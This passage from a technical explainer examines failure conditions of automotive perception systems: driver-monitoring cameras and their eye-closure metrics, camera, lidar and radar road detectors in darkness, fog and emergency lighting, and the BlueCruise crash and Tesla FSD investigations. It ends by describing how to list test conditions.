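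A mask hides the nose, mouth and chin, which can cause the face detector to fail. The monitor can at least detect that failure. If the detector still finds the face, the landmark model has to guess the positions of half its points, and errors in those points can shift the eye points too. The effect of a hat depends on the camera's position. A brim hides little from a camera that points up from the steering column, but it can completely hide the eyes from a camera near the mirror. A camera on the steering column can be blocked by a hand at the top of the wheel, or by a spoke during a turn. If the monitor doesn't count images without a detected face as "eyes closed", an obstruction lasting 11 images, about a third of a second, is enough to prevent a warning for a three-second closure.

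*An Occluded Stacked Hourglass Approach to Facial Landmark Localization and Occlusion Estimation* (2018) points out that drowsy people rub their eyes and cover their mouths when they yawn. A hand on the face can therefore be much more common during drowsiness events, when the monitor matters most, than in driving as a whole. The paper's network places 68 points on the face and estimates whether each one is covered, so that later steps can disregard the covered points.

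Cañas, Diez and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion-aware Driver Monitoring System using the Driver Monitoring Dataset*, describe a system that identifies the driver, estimates which region the driver is looking at, and detects whether something covers the face, so that it can indicate when its other outputs may be unreliable. They trained separate models on colour and infrared images and evaluated the system on the dataset and in real-world scenarios. The colour models performed better, possibly because far more colour photographs of faces are available for training. This is a drawback at night, when the system needs infrared. The system estimates gaze rather than drowsiness, so colour models may not be better at detecting eye closure.

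### Eye aspect ratio and PERCLOS

Nocentini and colleagues trace the eye aspect ratio to work by Soukupová and Čech in 2016. It uses six points: the corners *p₁* and *p₄*, two points on the upper lid, *p₂* and *p₃*, and the points below them on the lower lid, *p₆* and *p₅*. Writing |a − b| for the distance between two points,

EAR = ( |p₂ − p₆| + |p₃ − p₅| ) / ( 2 · |p₁ − p₄| )

The numerator adds two eyelid openings, and the 2 in the denominator turns the sum into an average. Because the numerator and denominator are both lengths in the same image, the ratio doesn't change when the driver moves closer to the camera.

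PERCLOS summarises many images. Let *h* be the lid opening in an image and *h₀* the same driver's normal opening when alert. The eye is closed by the fraction 1 − h/h₀, and over a window of *N* images

PERCLOS = 100% × (number of images with 1 − h/h₀ > 0.8) / N

*A Vision Based System for Monitoring the Loss of Attention* (2015) calculates PERCLOS over a three-minute window, which is 5,400 images for the invented monitor. An alert driver who blinks 15 times a minute, with the lids more than 80% closed for three images each time, has a PERCLOS of 2.5% (135 of 5,400). A single three-second closure adds only 1.7 percentage points. PERCLOS is therefore suited to detecting drowsiness that builds up over minutes. A monitor that has to react to a driver falling asleep also needs a faster rule.

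Many systems skip *h₀*. They label each eye open or closed with the same rule for everyone and report the share of "closed" labels as PERCLOS. They therefore compare drivers with an average face, although PERCLOS is defined by comparing drivers with themselves.

### One threshold and two drivers

The alert driver described earlier has lids that open 6 millimetres over an eye 30 millimetres wide. In this example, the developers also want to catch drivers before they fall asleep, so the monitor should warn when the lids stay at or below half their normal height for three seconds. A second driver, whose lids normally open 14 millimetres, is struggling to stay awake, and her lids have sunk to 7 millimetres. For simplicity, the two lid openings in the formula are equal.

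| All numbers invented | Alert, narrow eyes | Drowsy, wide eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal lid opening | 6 mm | 14 mm |
| Lid opening now | 6 mm | 7 mm |
| Eye aspect ratio now | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Label with a threshold of 0.22 | Closed | Open |
| Result after three seconds | False alert | Missed event |
| Opening as a share of the driver's own normal | 100% | 50% |

The drowsy driver's eyes are open wider than the alert driver's. The threshold on the eye-openness ratio can be no higher than 0.20 to avoid flagging the alert driver, but it must be above 0.23 to flag the drowsy one, so no single value works for both. More training data would not help, because the ratio alone doesn't show whether a driver is drowsy. A threshold of 0.20 would still flag the drowsy driver once she fell asleep, because the ratio is close to zero when the eyes are fully closed.

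Dividing by each driver's normal eye opening easily separates the two drivers, but the monitor has to measure that opening while the driver is alert. If the second driver is already drowsy when she starts the car, the monitor records 7 millimetres as her normal opening.

The same problem affects PERCLOS, which by definition counts eyes as closed when they are at least 80% closed. A threshold of 0.22 instead counts them as closed at 37% for a driver whose open eyes have a ratio of 0.35, and at 53% for the wide-eyed driver. The narrow-eyed driver gets a PERCLOS of 100% while looking at the road.

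Sawant, Kamble and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System Using MediaPipe and Eye Aspect Ratio*, used a fixed eye-aspect-ratio threshold of around 0.25, which is a lid opening of 7.5 millimetres on an eye 30 millimetres wide. They tested the system on ten people in front of a laptop webcam. They report that it was right 92% of the time, gave false alarms in 6% of instances under proper lighting and missed drowsiness in about 3%. It was a first-year student project, and the paper doesn't explain how these percentages fit together, so the stated causes of error are more useful than the rates. Most false alarms came when people covered part of the face with a hand or looked down. Misses often involved extreme head positions or very variable light.

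### Head position and seating

Geometry accounts for at least some of those errors. If the face tilts up or down relative to the camera by an angle α, the lid opening looks shorter. If it turns sideways by an angle β, the eye looks narrower. Treating the eye as flat, which it isn't quite,

measured ratio ≈ true ratio × cos α / cos β

A downward head tilt of 45 degrees lowers the measured eye aspect ratio (eye height divided by width) from 0.30 to 0.21, so a wide-awake driver falls below the threshold of 0.22. Looking down also lowers the upper lid, which reduces the ratio further. A sideways turn of 45 degrees raises the ratio from 0.16 to 0.23, so the classifier treats drooping eyes as open.

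Seating position affects the angle between the camera and the driver's face for a whole journey. A steering-column camera sits almost under the chin of a short driver close to the wheel, while a tall driver who leans back is far from the LEDs and may tilt his face away from the lens. Unlike a brief look at the radio, these postures affect thousands of consecutive images, so averaging over even three minutes doesn't help.

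### Make-up, skin tone and differences between groups

In a near-infrared image the pupil is often dark and the lid bright, and some classifiers rely on that difference. Eyeliner that absorbs near-infrared can put a dark line across a closed lid, and these classifiers may then label the eye as slightly open. How dark an eyeliner looks has little to do with whether it absorbs near-infrared, and the same is true of sunglasses.

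Skin tones differ less in near-infrared than in a colour photograph, because melanin absorbs less light at these wavelengths. They still differ, so one exposure setting may suit some faces better than others. The landmark model may also work less well for some groups if developers first trained it on colour photographs in which those groups were rare.

*Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review for Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, lists skin colour, lid opening, glasses, facial hair and posture among the factors that may cause problems for camera systems. Suppliers told the reviewers that making a system work for every driver is still challenging, but the review gives no error rates by group. Eight of the 20 participants in Nocentini and colleagues' study wore glasses, but the study did not report accuracy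 for them separately. For narrow eyes, the mechanism is clear from the geometry, but the size of the effect in current cars is not. For skin tone in near-infrared images, even the direction of any effect is hard to predict.

A useful comparison would need many people in each group, since images of the same person are not independent, and everyone would have to be recorded with the same camera in the same light. Some training sets have fallen far short of this. *Driver Safety Development Real Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System* (2020) adds 4,157 new images to an older collection of eye images, which it describes as containing only Chinese faces. The new images cover several distances, angles and types of glasses, but they come from four people, so they vary widely in pose and very little in eye shape.

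### Squinting, laughing and other look-alikes

Squinting can cause a false alert even when every measurement is right. A driver heading into a low sun may narrow her eyes from 10 millimetres to 5, which on an eye 30 millimetres wide lowers the height-to-width ratio from 0.33 to 0.17. A personal baseline doesn't help, because her eyes are open to 50% of their normal height, the same as those of the drowsy driver in the table. To tell the two apart, the monitor needs another signal, such as the tension in the cheeks and brows or the speed at which the lids move.

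Laughing narrows the eyes, as drowsiness does, though usually for less time. Yawning may mean drowsiness, but singing and talking also open the mouth. When a driver looks down at the centre console, the camera image shows mostly the upper eyelid.

Ahsani and Khalaj (2025), in *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware*, deal with behaviours that look alike in two ways. First, they train the network on about 800,000 images with 17 behaviour labels, some of which exist only to reduce likely confusions. For instance, a separate label for touching hair or applying make-up means that an image of a hand near the head need not be classified as either "phone" or "safe driving". Second, the system raises an alert only if the network gives a behaviour a probability of at least 0.75 in every image for about a second.

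The second measure removes brief gestures, but not ten minutes of squinting. It can also miss a microsleep. Suppose the probability exceeds 0.75 in 98% of the images of a sleeping driver, independently from image to image (invented figures). At 20 images a second, a given one-second stretch then qualifies only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), because a single image below the threshold breaks the run. The system gets more chances during a long closure, but may get only one during a one-second microsleep. The invented monitor's rule of 80 in 90 tolerates single errors better but reacts more slowly.

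### Acted and real drowsiness

Sawant and colleagues asked people to imitate drowsiness, and Nocentini and colleagues asked them to close their eyes and pretend to sleep. Acting is a sensible way to test the early steps of the chain, because whether a classifier recognises a closed eye behind tinted glasses depends on the eyelid and the glasses, not on why the eye is closed. Actors can also repeat the same closure with and without the glasses, which sleepy people can't do on request.

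Acted data are a poor guide to how often a classifier misses real drowsiness. People pretending to sleep shut both eyes firmly and keep them shut, while real drowsiness can involve half-closed lids, slow blinks, an empty stare, or a driver who rubs her face and sits up straight to fight it. The data also depend on how the actors imagine each state. In the train-driver study, the network often mistook illness for sleep, probably because several participants slumped forward or tilted their heads back in both roles. When the only categories were "alert" and "not alert", accuracy was above 99%, partly because an actor with closed eyes looks very different from one who is pressing buttons.

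Testing whether a system detects real drowsiness requires a reference that doesn't depend on the camera. *A Vision Based System for Monitoring the Loss of Attention* used recordings of brain activity (EEG) as the reference, and also tested the system on board a vehicle by day and by night. Its best-known figure, a hit rate of 98.6%, measures how well the system tells open eyes from closed ones, not the share of drowsy drivers it would catch. Abe's review found that PERCLOS doesn't respond to every drowsy person, even when the eye labels are right.

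Tests on public roads would be the most realistic, but Deans and colleagues note that researchers can't ethically ask participants to drive tired there. They also note that Euro NCAP's recommended detection rates, 40% for drowsiness, microsleep and sleep, are far below those in laboratory papers. Caution about false alerts may explain part of the gap, but the gap still suggests that a 99% detection rate is unrealistic in a car.

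### What manufacturers say about their own systems

Owner's manuals confirm many of these conditions. Nissan's manual for the 2025 Leaf warns that the monitor may not detect the driver's condition if something hides part of the face, head or eyes. Its examples include sunglasses with strong infrared protection, masks, hats, hair, eyeliner and piercings around the eyes. It also lists a steering wheel in front of the lens, a hand on the face, unusual posture, eyes narrowed against glare, and other devices in the car that use infrared light. Those devices are plausibly a problem because the camera relies on controlling its own lighting.

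Deans and colleagues found similar statements from other manufacturers. General Motors says sunglasses, hats and other clothing may interfere with its monitoring camera. Mercedes-Benz says its Drive Pilot system, which takes over the driving in some conditions, is unavailable if the camera can't capture the driver's eyes, and lists very dark, polarising and infrared-blocking lenses as possible causes. The RVS-350, a unit that owners can add to any vehicle, is specified to work with sunglasses but not for people with one eye, white eyebrows, or rough scars or wrinkles around the eyebrows. It normally warns after two seconds of eye closure, but waits four to seven seconds if the driver was talking or moving a lot beforehand. That delay presumably reduces false alerts, but it also means a slower warning for a driver who nods off in mid-conversation.

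Manuals list conditions in which driver monitoring may fail but don't give error rates, and manufacturers have legal reasons to list more conditions. "May not detect" could mean one miss in a thousand or a miss every time. The list is most useful for choosing which conditions to test.

A hands-free driving system can be designed not to start when it can't detect the driver's eyes. Deans and colleagues remark that manufacturers can do this because the feature is optional, so the driver has to suit the technology. Disabling a drowsiness warning doesn't solve the problem, because the driver will drive anyway.

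Independent measurements are scarce. Deans and colleagues found none for the add-on systems they compared. Suppliers often advertise large reductions in fatigue incidents after installation, such as the 93% claimed for one system, but they generally don't publish the data behind these claims.

### The BlueCruise crashes

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at night on American highways, killing three people. Both cars were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free mode, which steers and controls speed while a camera on the steering column checks whether the driver is watching the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines the driver monitoring in detail.

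The monitor was designed to warn the driver after he had looked away for five seconds continuously, but any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the count. In the five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver spent four seconds looking at the console, in glances of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each glance he looked at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitor classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert in those five seconds. It had warned him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

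The monitor's alert rule was too lenient, so this was a design gap rather than a perception failure. The NTSB's account relies on the monitor's own gaze data and doesn't conclude that the monitor misread where the driver was looking. Under the rule, a driver could look away for five seconds, glance back at the road for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely, spending 96% of the time looking elsewhere without an alert. Euro NCAP's criterion, by contrast, adds up repeated glances away and requires two seconds of looking at the road to reset the count.

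Such a rule would also magnify perception errors. Suppose a monitor takes five gaze readings a second and misclassifies 3% of off-road glances as "road", at random (invented figures). A five-second look away then has a 47% chance of producing 25 correct readings in a row (0.97²⁵), so more than half of all alerts would come late. A test of single images could miss this problem, because the classifier would be right 97% of the time.

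The Philadelphia crash is less clear-cut. The monitor recorded the driver looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds, and an image from two seconds before impact shows her with both eyes open and a rectangular object in her hand, apparently at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators recreated her position in another car of the same model and asked a test driver to look at markers on the windscreen and dashboard and at a phone held at the top of the wheel, upright and sideways. Whenever he looked at the phone, the monitor classified his gaze as "Front Windshield". When he looked at points just below the windscreen, it correctly classified his gaze as off the road.

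The gaze estimate was good enough to separate neighbouring zones, but a driver's gaze has the same direction whether she is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. The camera faces the driver and can't record what lies between the wheel and the windscreen. A better gaze classifier would not fix this. The designers would need another cue, such as the hand holding the phone, or a specification that no longer treats looking forward as watching the road. The test shows that the driver could have used her phone without triggering an alert, and the NTSB thinks she probably was using it. She was also impaired by alcohol, which the monitor wasn't designed to detect either.

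According to ArcaMax, a Ford spokesperson said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This finding is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because a gap in the specification is not an equipment failure.

Ford designed this monitor to detect distraction only, so neither crash shows how well the camera detects drowsiness. The car had a separate drowsiness feature based on variations in steering, which works only while the driver steers. In the single image from the San Antonio car, the driver's left eye appears closed and his right eye partly open, but that isn't enough to distinguish a blink from a drooping lid. The NTSB attributed the crash to distraction. If the driver had been falling asleep, neither feature was designed to detect it in hands-free mode.

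## Where detectors that watch the road fail

A road detector has to find cars and pedestrians a hundred metres away or more in any weather, whereas a driver monitor works at about arm's length and provides its own lighting. Road detectors use cameras, lidar, radar or a combination of them, and each sensor loses information in different conditions. Some failures therefore begin in the sensors, before any model processes the data.

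### Cameras in darkness, sun, fog and rain

A camera pixel counts photons, and the count fluctuates by about its square root. Suppose the road surface gives 1,000 photons per pixel and a pedestrian's dark coat gives 500. The difference of 500 is far larger than the noise in that difference, which is about 39 (√1,500). With a hundredth of the light, the counts are 10 and 5, and the difference of 5 barely exceeds the noise of about 4. A detector can combine many pixels, so it may still find a nearby person in the dark, but it is more likely to miss a distant person, who covers only a few pixels.

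Low sun can overload the sensor, as it does in the cabin. Its light also scatters inside the lens and on a dirty windscreen, which adds stray light to the whole image and reduces contrast. If stray light adds 1,000 to two areas with values of 100 and 50, they become 1,100 and 1,050, so the brighter area goes from twice as bright as the other to only about 5% brighter.

Fog scatters light out of the path between an object and the camera and scatters other light into it. The object's contrast with its background therefore falls with distance *d*:

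C = C₀ · e^(−αd)

Here *C₀* is the contrast without fog, and α describes how dense the fog is. Visibility *V* is roughly the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so α is about 3/V. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a car 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast.

A raindrop on the windscreen in front of the camera acts as a small lens and fills part of the image with blurred light from elsewhere in the scene. It stays in place until the wiper removes it, so it can hide a distant car in many consecutive images.

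Many LED traffic lights flicker too fast for people to notice, but a camera with a short exposure can capture them while they are off. In an invented example, an LED is on for 2.5 of every 10 milliseconds, and a camera with a one-millisecond exposure catches it completely dark 65% of the time. Cameras normally use such short exposures in bright sun, so a working traffic light can look switched off even when visibility is good.

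### Lidar and radar

Lidar times the return of its own laser pulses. For a surface that fills the beam, the strength of the returned signal is proportional to

ρ · e^(−2αR) / R²

where ρ is the share of light that the surface reflects and *R* is its distance. The exponent contains a 2 because the light crosses the fog twice. Take an invented lidar that can just detect a white car at 200 metres in clear air, and assume that fog weakens its light as much as visible light, which is roughly right.

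| Maximum range (invented lidar) | White car (ρ = 80%) | Black car (ρ = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 200 m | 71 m |
| Fog, visibility 100 m | 48 m | 29 m |

Darkness does not affect these ranges, because lidar supplies its own light. Distant objects also return fewer points. If the lidar takes a measurement every 0.1 degrees horizontally and every 0.2 degrees vertically, a standing adult returns about 56 points at 50 metres, 14 at 100 and three or four at 200. With only four points, a detector has little chance of telling a person from a post.

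Raindrops weaken the lidar pulse and return stray points. Spray is worse because a lorry's wheels can throw up a cloud dense enough to look like a solid object. The detector may then report an obstacle that isn't there or miss the lorry behind the cloud. Reflective road signs and number plates can send enough light straight back to overload the receiver and produce false points around them. A polished or wet surface deflects the beam like a mirror, so the lidar may get no return.

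Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long. Fog droplets, at around a hundredth of a millimetre, hardly affect them, though heavy rain weakens the signal somewhat. But the radar's resolution is coarse. An antenna 10 centimetres wide can separate directions about 2.2 degrees apart, which is nearly 4 metres at a distance of 100 metres, more than the width of a lane. Such a radar can't easily tell a car stopped in the lane from a roadside sign. Bridges and manhole covers also return strong signals, so developers often make the software discount stationary objects to prevent needless braking. As a result, it may also discount a parked fire engine.

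### Emergency lights at night

A detector that fails near the emergency lights of police cars and ambulances is dangerous because these vehicles use their lights where something already blocks the road. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams et al., 2025) investigated the effect after 16 documented crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, hit parked emergency vehicles. Earlier accounts had named driver distraction as a primary cause, but the technical causes remained unclear.

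In the basic experiment, the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 recorded a white Honda Civic fitted with blue and red emergency lights. The lights were off for 15 seconds and on for the next 15. The researchers ran four widely used object detectors on every frame. These detectors give each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software ignores objects that score below a chosen threshold. With the lights off, the car's score stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it fluctuated, at times dropping below 0.4 in three of the detectors. In one pair of frames from the Tesla camera, a detector called SSD scored the car at 0.98 without the lights and 0.03 with them.

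The lights scatter inside the lens and change the colours of the car in the image. Two findings support this as the cause of the drops in the detectors' scores. A light sensor in the laboratory recorded about 1.3 flashes per second from one set of lights, and the scores rose and fell at the same rate. The drops also appeared with all seven driver-assistance cameras in the study and with a smartphone.

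Darkness and emergency lights do much more harm together than alone. The researchers filmed a grey Ford Fiesta from five metres away at 15-minute intervals as night fell. Detection scores stayed high if there was enough daylight or if the emergency lights were off. With the lights on, the lowest score from one detector, Faster R-CNN, fell from 0.95 in bright daylight to 0.59 in darkness.

"Emergency lights" is still too broad a description of this failure region. Faster R-CNN scored the car above 0.9 in 90% of frames with a set of blue lights, but below 0.4 in 20% of frames with a set of red and blue lights. Anyone who tested only the blue set would have concluded that this detector had little trouble with emergency lights.

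Driving systems often add a tracker, which links the detections of an object from one frame to the next, but none of the three trackers that Feldman and colleagues tried compensated for the drops. Whether the gaps matter also depends on the braking rule. As with drowsiness warnings, a rule that requires an unbroken run of detections is the most vulnerable. At 24 frames a second, one flash cycle lasts about 18 frames. If the detector misses the car in 4 consecutive frames of each cycle (an invented figure), a rule that requires 15 detections in a row will never trigger.

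The experiments tested only the detectors, and no car had to brake. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's own detector or to the detailed crash data. The four detectors they tested were trained on a general collection of photographs, and one trained on large amounts of driving data might do better. The results make it plausible that emergency lights contributed to the crashes but don't establish that they caused any. In response to the findings, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) said it was aware of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights.

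The study also tested a remedy that combines a filter to remove flare with a detector retrained on artificial flashes. On videos of real emergency vehicles, this raised the YOLOv3 detector's average confidence score for vehicles from 0.50 to 0.71, and the share of scores above 0.5 rose from 51% to 100%. But the share above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%, so the benefit depends on the confidence threshold. The proposed system also keeps the original detector running, which preserves its false detections as well as its correct ones. The study didn't report how often the system detected vehicles that weren't there.

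### What a score for night, rain or fog measures

Developers often compare detectors on large collections of driving images sorted by weather and time of day. A low score for fog is a good reason to look more closely, but a detector with a high score for night can still fail in night scenes that the collection lacks. Feldman and colleagues sorted BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images, by average brightness and counted about 27,500 night images. They found that it lacked night images with emergency lights switched on, so a detector could do well on all of its night images and still miss a fire engine with its lights on.

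The groups can also differ in more than weather. Suppose a detector finds 90% of near cars and 50% of distant cars, whether it rains or not. If 75% of the cars in the dry images are near, but only 50% of those in the rainy images, the detector finds 80% of all cars in the dry images and 70% in the rainy ones, even though rain has no effect on it. Comparing cars at similar distances would reveal this, and so would recording the same scene with and without the condition, as in the experiment with the Honda Civic.

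Fog can also inflate a detector's score. Annotators who label the foggy images by eye can't mark a car that the fog hides completely, so when the detector misses that car too, the miss doesn't count. A reference that works in fog, such as positions recorded by equipment on the other cars, avoids this problem.

### Unusual people, loads and vehicles

A detector can fail on a clear day with excellent sensor data when an object looks unlike those it was trained on. Someone crouching to change a tyre has a different outline from the walking adults common in most training sets. An overturned lorry shows its underside, which few training images contain. Lidar may return hundreds of points from that lorry, yet a detector that reports only familiar types of object can still discard them. A separate check for solid objects of any type in the car's path helps in such cases.

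Loads can mislead a detector without preventing a detection. A bicycle on a rear rack may lead it to report a cyclist. Planks may also stick out 2 metres beyond a 10-metre lorry. If the detector outlines only the lorry, the outline covers 83% of the full length. A common scoring rule accepts any overlap above 50%, so the benchmark counts the detection as correct, even though the real gap to the planks is 2 metres shorter than the system calculates.

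Many detectors can also miss partly hidden people when they remove duplicate detections. These detectors first propose several overlapping boxes for each object and then delete the duplicates. A typical rule deletes the lower-scoring of two boxes if the area they share exceeds half of the total area they cover. If two people stand one behind the other, their boxes might be equally tall, 60 pixels wide and offset horizontally by 15 pixels. The boxes would then share 45 of the 75 pixels of width they cover, or 60%, so the rule would delete one of them even though the network had detected both people. More training images wouldn't necessarily help, because training doesn't change the deletion rule.

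### Reflective clothing in front of a braking car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by car insurers, tested how automatic braking responds to pedestrians who dress to be noticed. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024), a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester each drove at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road at night, and had to brake by themselves. The dummy's outfits included plain black clothes, a reflective jacket, and black clothes with reflective strips like those that road workers wear.

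Streetsblog USA's *Alarming report shows that two auto braking systems can't see people* (2025) gives results for three levels of street lighting (none, 10 lux, and the federally recommended 20 lux). The CR-V and the CX-5 hit the dummy wearing reflective strips in every trial, and the CR-V also hit the dummy wearing the reflective jacket every time. The Forester stopped in every trial but one, with reflective strips at 10 lux. In that trial it lost more than 80% of its speed before impact, so it hit the dummy at below 8 km/h, with less than 4% of its original kinetic energy.

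The test used whole vehicles, so it measured the outcome that matters to a pedestrian but couldn't identify the cause. One plausible explanation is that reflective material sends the headlights' beam back towards the car, so the camera records a few bright bars and a very dark body. The detector may not recognise the bars as a person if its training data contained few such images. The camera could also make the body even darker by adjusting its exposure to the bright strips.

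The standard ratings did not predict this result. The dummies in the standard IIHS test wear black shirts and blue trousers, according to the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2025). In the night version of that test, the CR-V had earned "advanced" and the Forester "superior", the top rating; IIHS had not rated the CX-5. Three cars are too few to show how common the problem is, but their results show that a good result with one outfit need not carry over to another.

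Crash statistics also show that these systems work poorly at night. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* reports that automatic pedestrian braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes a negligible difference on dark roads. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

### The investigation of Tesla's driving software

Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating crashes of Teslas in glare, fog and dust while Full Self-Driving (FSD) was engaged. FSD requires driver supervision and relies entirely on cameras. It includes a run-time monitor that should detect degraded images and warn the driver. The investigation covers this monitor as well as the detection of objects on the road.

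On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA says the investigation now covers 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million in the earlier stage. Its closing summary of that earlier stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency says that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

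These are the agency's observations about individual crashes. The claim that FSD has a safety defect remains an allegation. NHTSA still used the term "alleged defect" in a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, which Tesla had until 12 August to answer. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* indicates that the investigation was still open in October.

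AP's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) states that, according to Tesla, newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes. NHTSA writes more cautiously that, by Tesla's analysis, an update to the monitor "may have affected" three of them. An earlier warning might not have prevented the crashes, because the driver could have had too little time to respond or could have ignored it.

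Tesla has also said that a new technique, "direct photon counting", eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In March, NHTSA didn't know which cars had it. If the technique feeds the network raw sensor values instead of a processed image, it could recover detail that the processing discards. It couldn't recover detail from an overloaded pixel, or restore the contrast that fog removes before the light reaches the lens.

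In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for much of what an engineer would need to map the failure region. Tesla has to give the distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also has to list the conditions the monitor can't recognise and state how many examples of fog, glare and dust its training and test data contain. NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

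Even complete answers might not yield a crash rate for fog. In its letter, NHTSA requests total mileage by month, model and driving mode, but not by visibility, so the number of miles driven in fog would still be unknown. The number of crashes is also uncertain, because NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. Nine crashes are enough to justify an investigation, but they don't show how often FSD fails in poor visibility.

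### Would more sensors solve the problem?

Many critics think Tesla should have kept radar, which it began to phase out in 2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* argues that the conditions that trouble FSD's cameras have little effect on radar or lidar. In fog, this is largely correct for radar but not for lidar, because fog weakens the laser pulse on the way out and on the way back. In the invented example, fog cut lidar's range for a white car from 200 metres to 48. Glare affects lidar much less.

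The crashes that prompted the PaniCar study also suggest that adding radar is not a simple remedy. Feldman and colleagues point out that it is still unexplained why the cars' radar did not detect the parked emergency vehicles. In the reflective-clothing test, the Forester, which relies on a pair of cameras, did better than the CR-V and the CX-5, which combine a camera with radar. The three cars differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that radar is useless, but having it was clearly not enough.

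How often a car misses obstacles or brakes needlessly depends heavily on how its software combines the sensors, which engineers call fusion. Suppose that in fog the camera misses 60% of stopped cars and the radar misses 10%, independently of each other. Suppose also that the camera alone causes one needless braking per 1,000 hours and the radar alone causes 20.

| Rule (all numbers invented) | Missed cars in fog | Needless braking per 1,000 hours |
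|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports a car | 6% | About 21 |
| Brake only if both do | 64% | Close to 0 |

With the second rule, adding radar makes the system slightly worse in fog than the camera alone. Manufacturers have reason to want confirmation from both sensors, because needless braking annoys drivers, can cause rear-end collisions and can attract regulators' attention. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed a separate investigation on 2 July, citing a low demonstrated hazard. In a post quoted by Jalopnik, Elon Musk gave a related reason for dropping radar, arguing that it had made the combined signal noisier.

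A better system would rely on the radar in fog and on the camera in clear air. But it would first have to recognise the fog, and Tesla's monitor allegedly fails at this kind of task. A network can learn how to weigh the sensors, but if nearly all its training data come from clear days, it gains little from learning when not to rely on the camera. Fusion can shrink a failure region considerably if the added sensor works in that condition and the software uses it there. Engineers have to test the combined system in each condition, because the specifications of the individual sensors don't determine how it will behave.

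### From a missed detection to a collision

According to a review of the field quoted by Feldman and colleagues, "AI component-level errors do not necessarily lead to system-level effects", such as collisions. One reason is that the same detection distance can be long enough at low speed and too short at high speed. Suppose a car needs half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It stops in 69 metres from 100 km/h and in 21 metres from 50 km/h. In fog, the invented lidar would detect a stationary white car at 48 metres and a black one at 29. At 50 km/h the approaching car would stop in time for both. At 100 km/h it would hit the white car at about 62 km/h and the black one at about 85.

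The collision may also be avoided if the detector finds the object again a few frames later, the car is already slowing for another reason, or the driver brakes. Each of these depends on its own conditions. For example, a tired driver in fog is less likely to brake in time.

A collision doesn't prove a detection error either. Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The cones, flares and emergency lights made the scene resemble the PaniCar experiments. According to Digital Trends, the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged, but investigators had not confirmed this. If the system was active, the camera, the detector, the braking rule and the driver monitor are all possible causes, and the car's logs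 could help distinguish between them.

The distance at which a detection becomes useless varies even more between cars and trains. A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 0.7 metres per second squared (an assumed rate) needs about 1,400 metres to stop. At that distance, a person on the track is about 8 pixels wide in a camera that spreads 4,000 pixels over 10 degrees. In a light mist with a visibility of 1,000 metres, an obstacle keeps 81% of its contrast at 69 metres, the car's stopping distance from 100 km/h, so the mist would hardly affect a road detector. At 1,400 metres the obstacle keeps only 1.5%, so the same camera and network on a train would probably detect the person too late.

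## Listing the conditions to test

Emergency lights, reflective jackets and infrared-blocking lenses drew attention one at a time, often after a crash. Testers of a new system need to list such conditions beforehand so they can plan tests for them. Making the list takes five steps: state the operational design domain, break it into factors, divide each factor into levels, remove impossible combinations, and rank the rest by exposure and severity.

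### From the design domain to a ranked list

The operational design domain for the invented monitor might be any licensed driver, in any seat position that allows safe driving, at any hour, above 20 km/h. Most of these conditions concern the driver, and the manufacturer doesn't choose who drives the car. Excluding dark sunglasses would shorten the list of conditions to test, but drivers would still wear them. An exclusion helps only if the car can recognise the excluded condition and respond to it.

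The engineer then breaks the domain into factors such as light, eyewear and seat position. A factor should be something a tester can set or measure. "Difficult light" is too vague, so the engineer has to replace it with factors such as the illuminance at the driver's face in lux and the direction of the sun.

Many factors vary continuously, so the engineer has to choose a few levels of each. Testing only the two ends of the range can miss failures in between. For example, the monitor may detect that the eyes aren't visible when a lens blocks all near-infrared light, but find a faint eye and misread it when the lens blocks only half the light.

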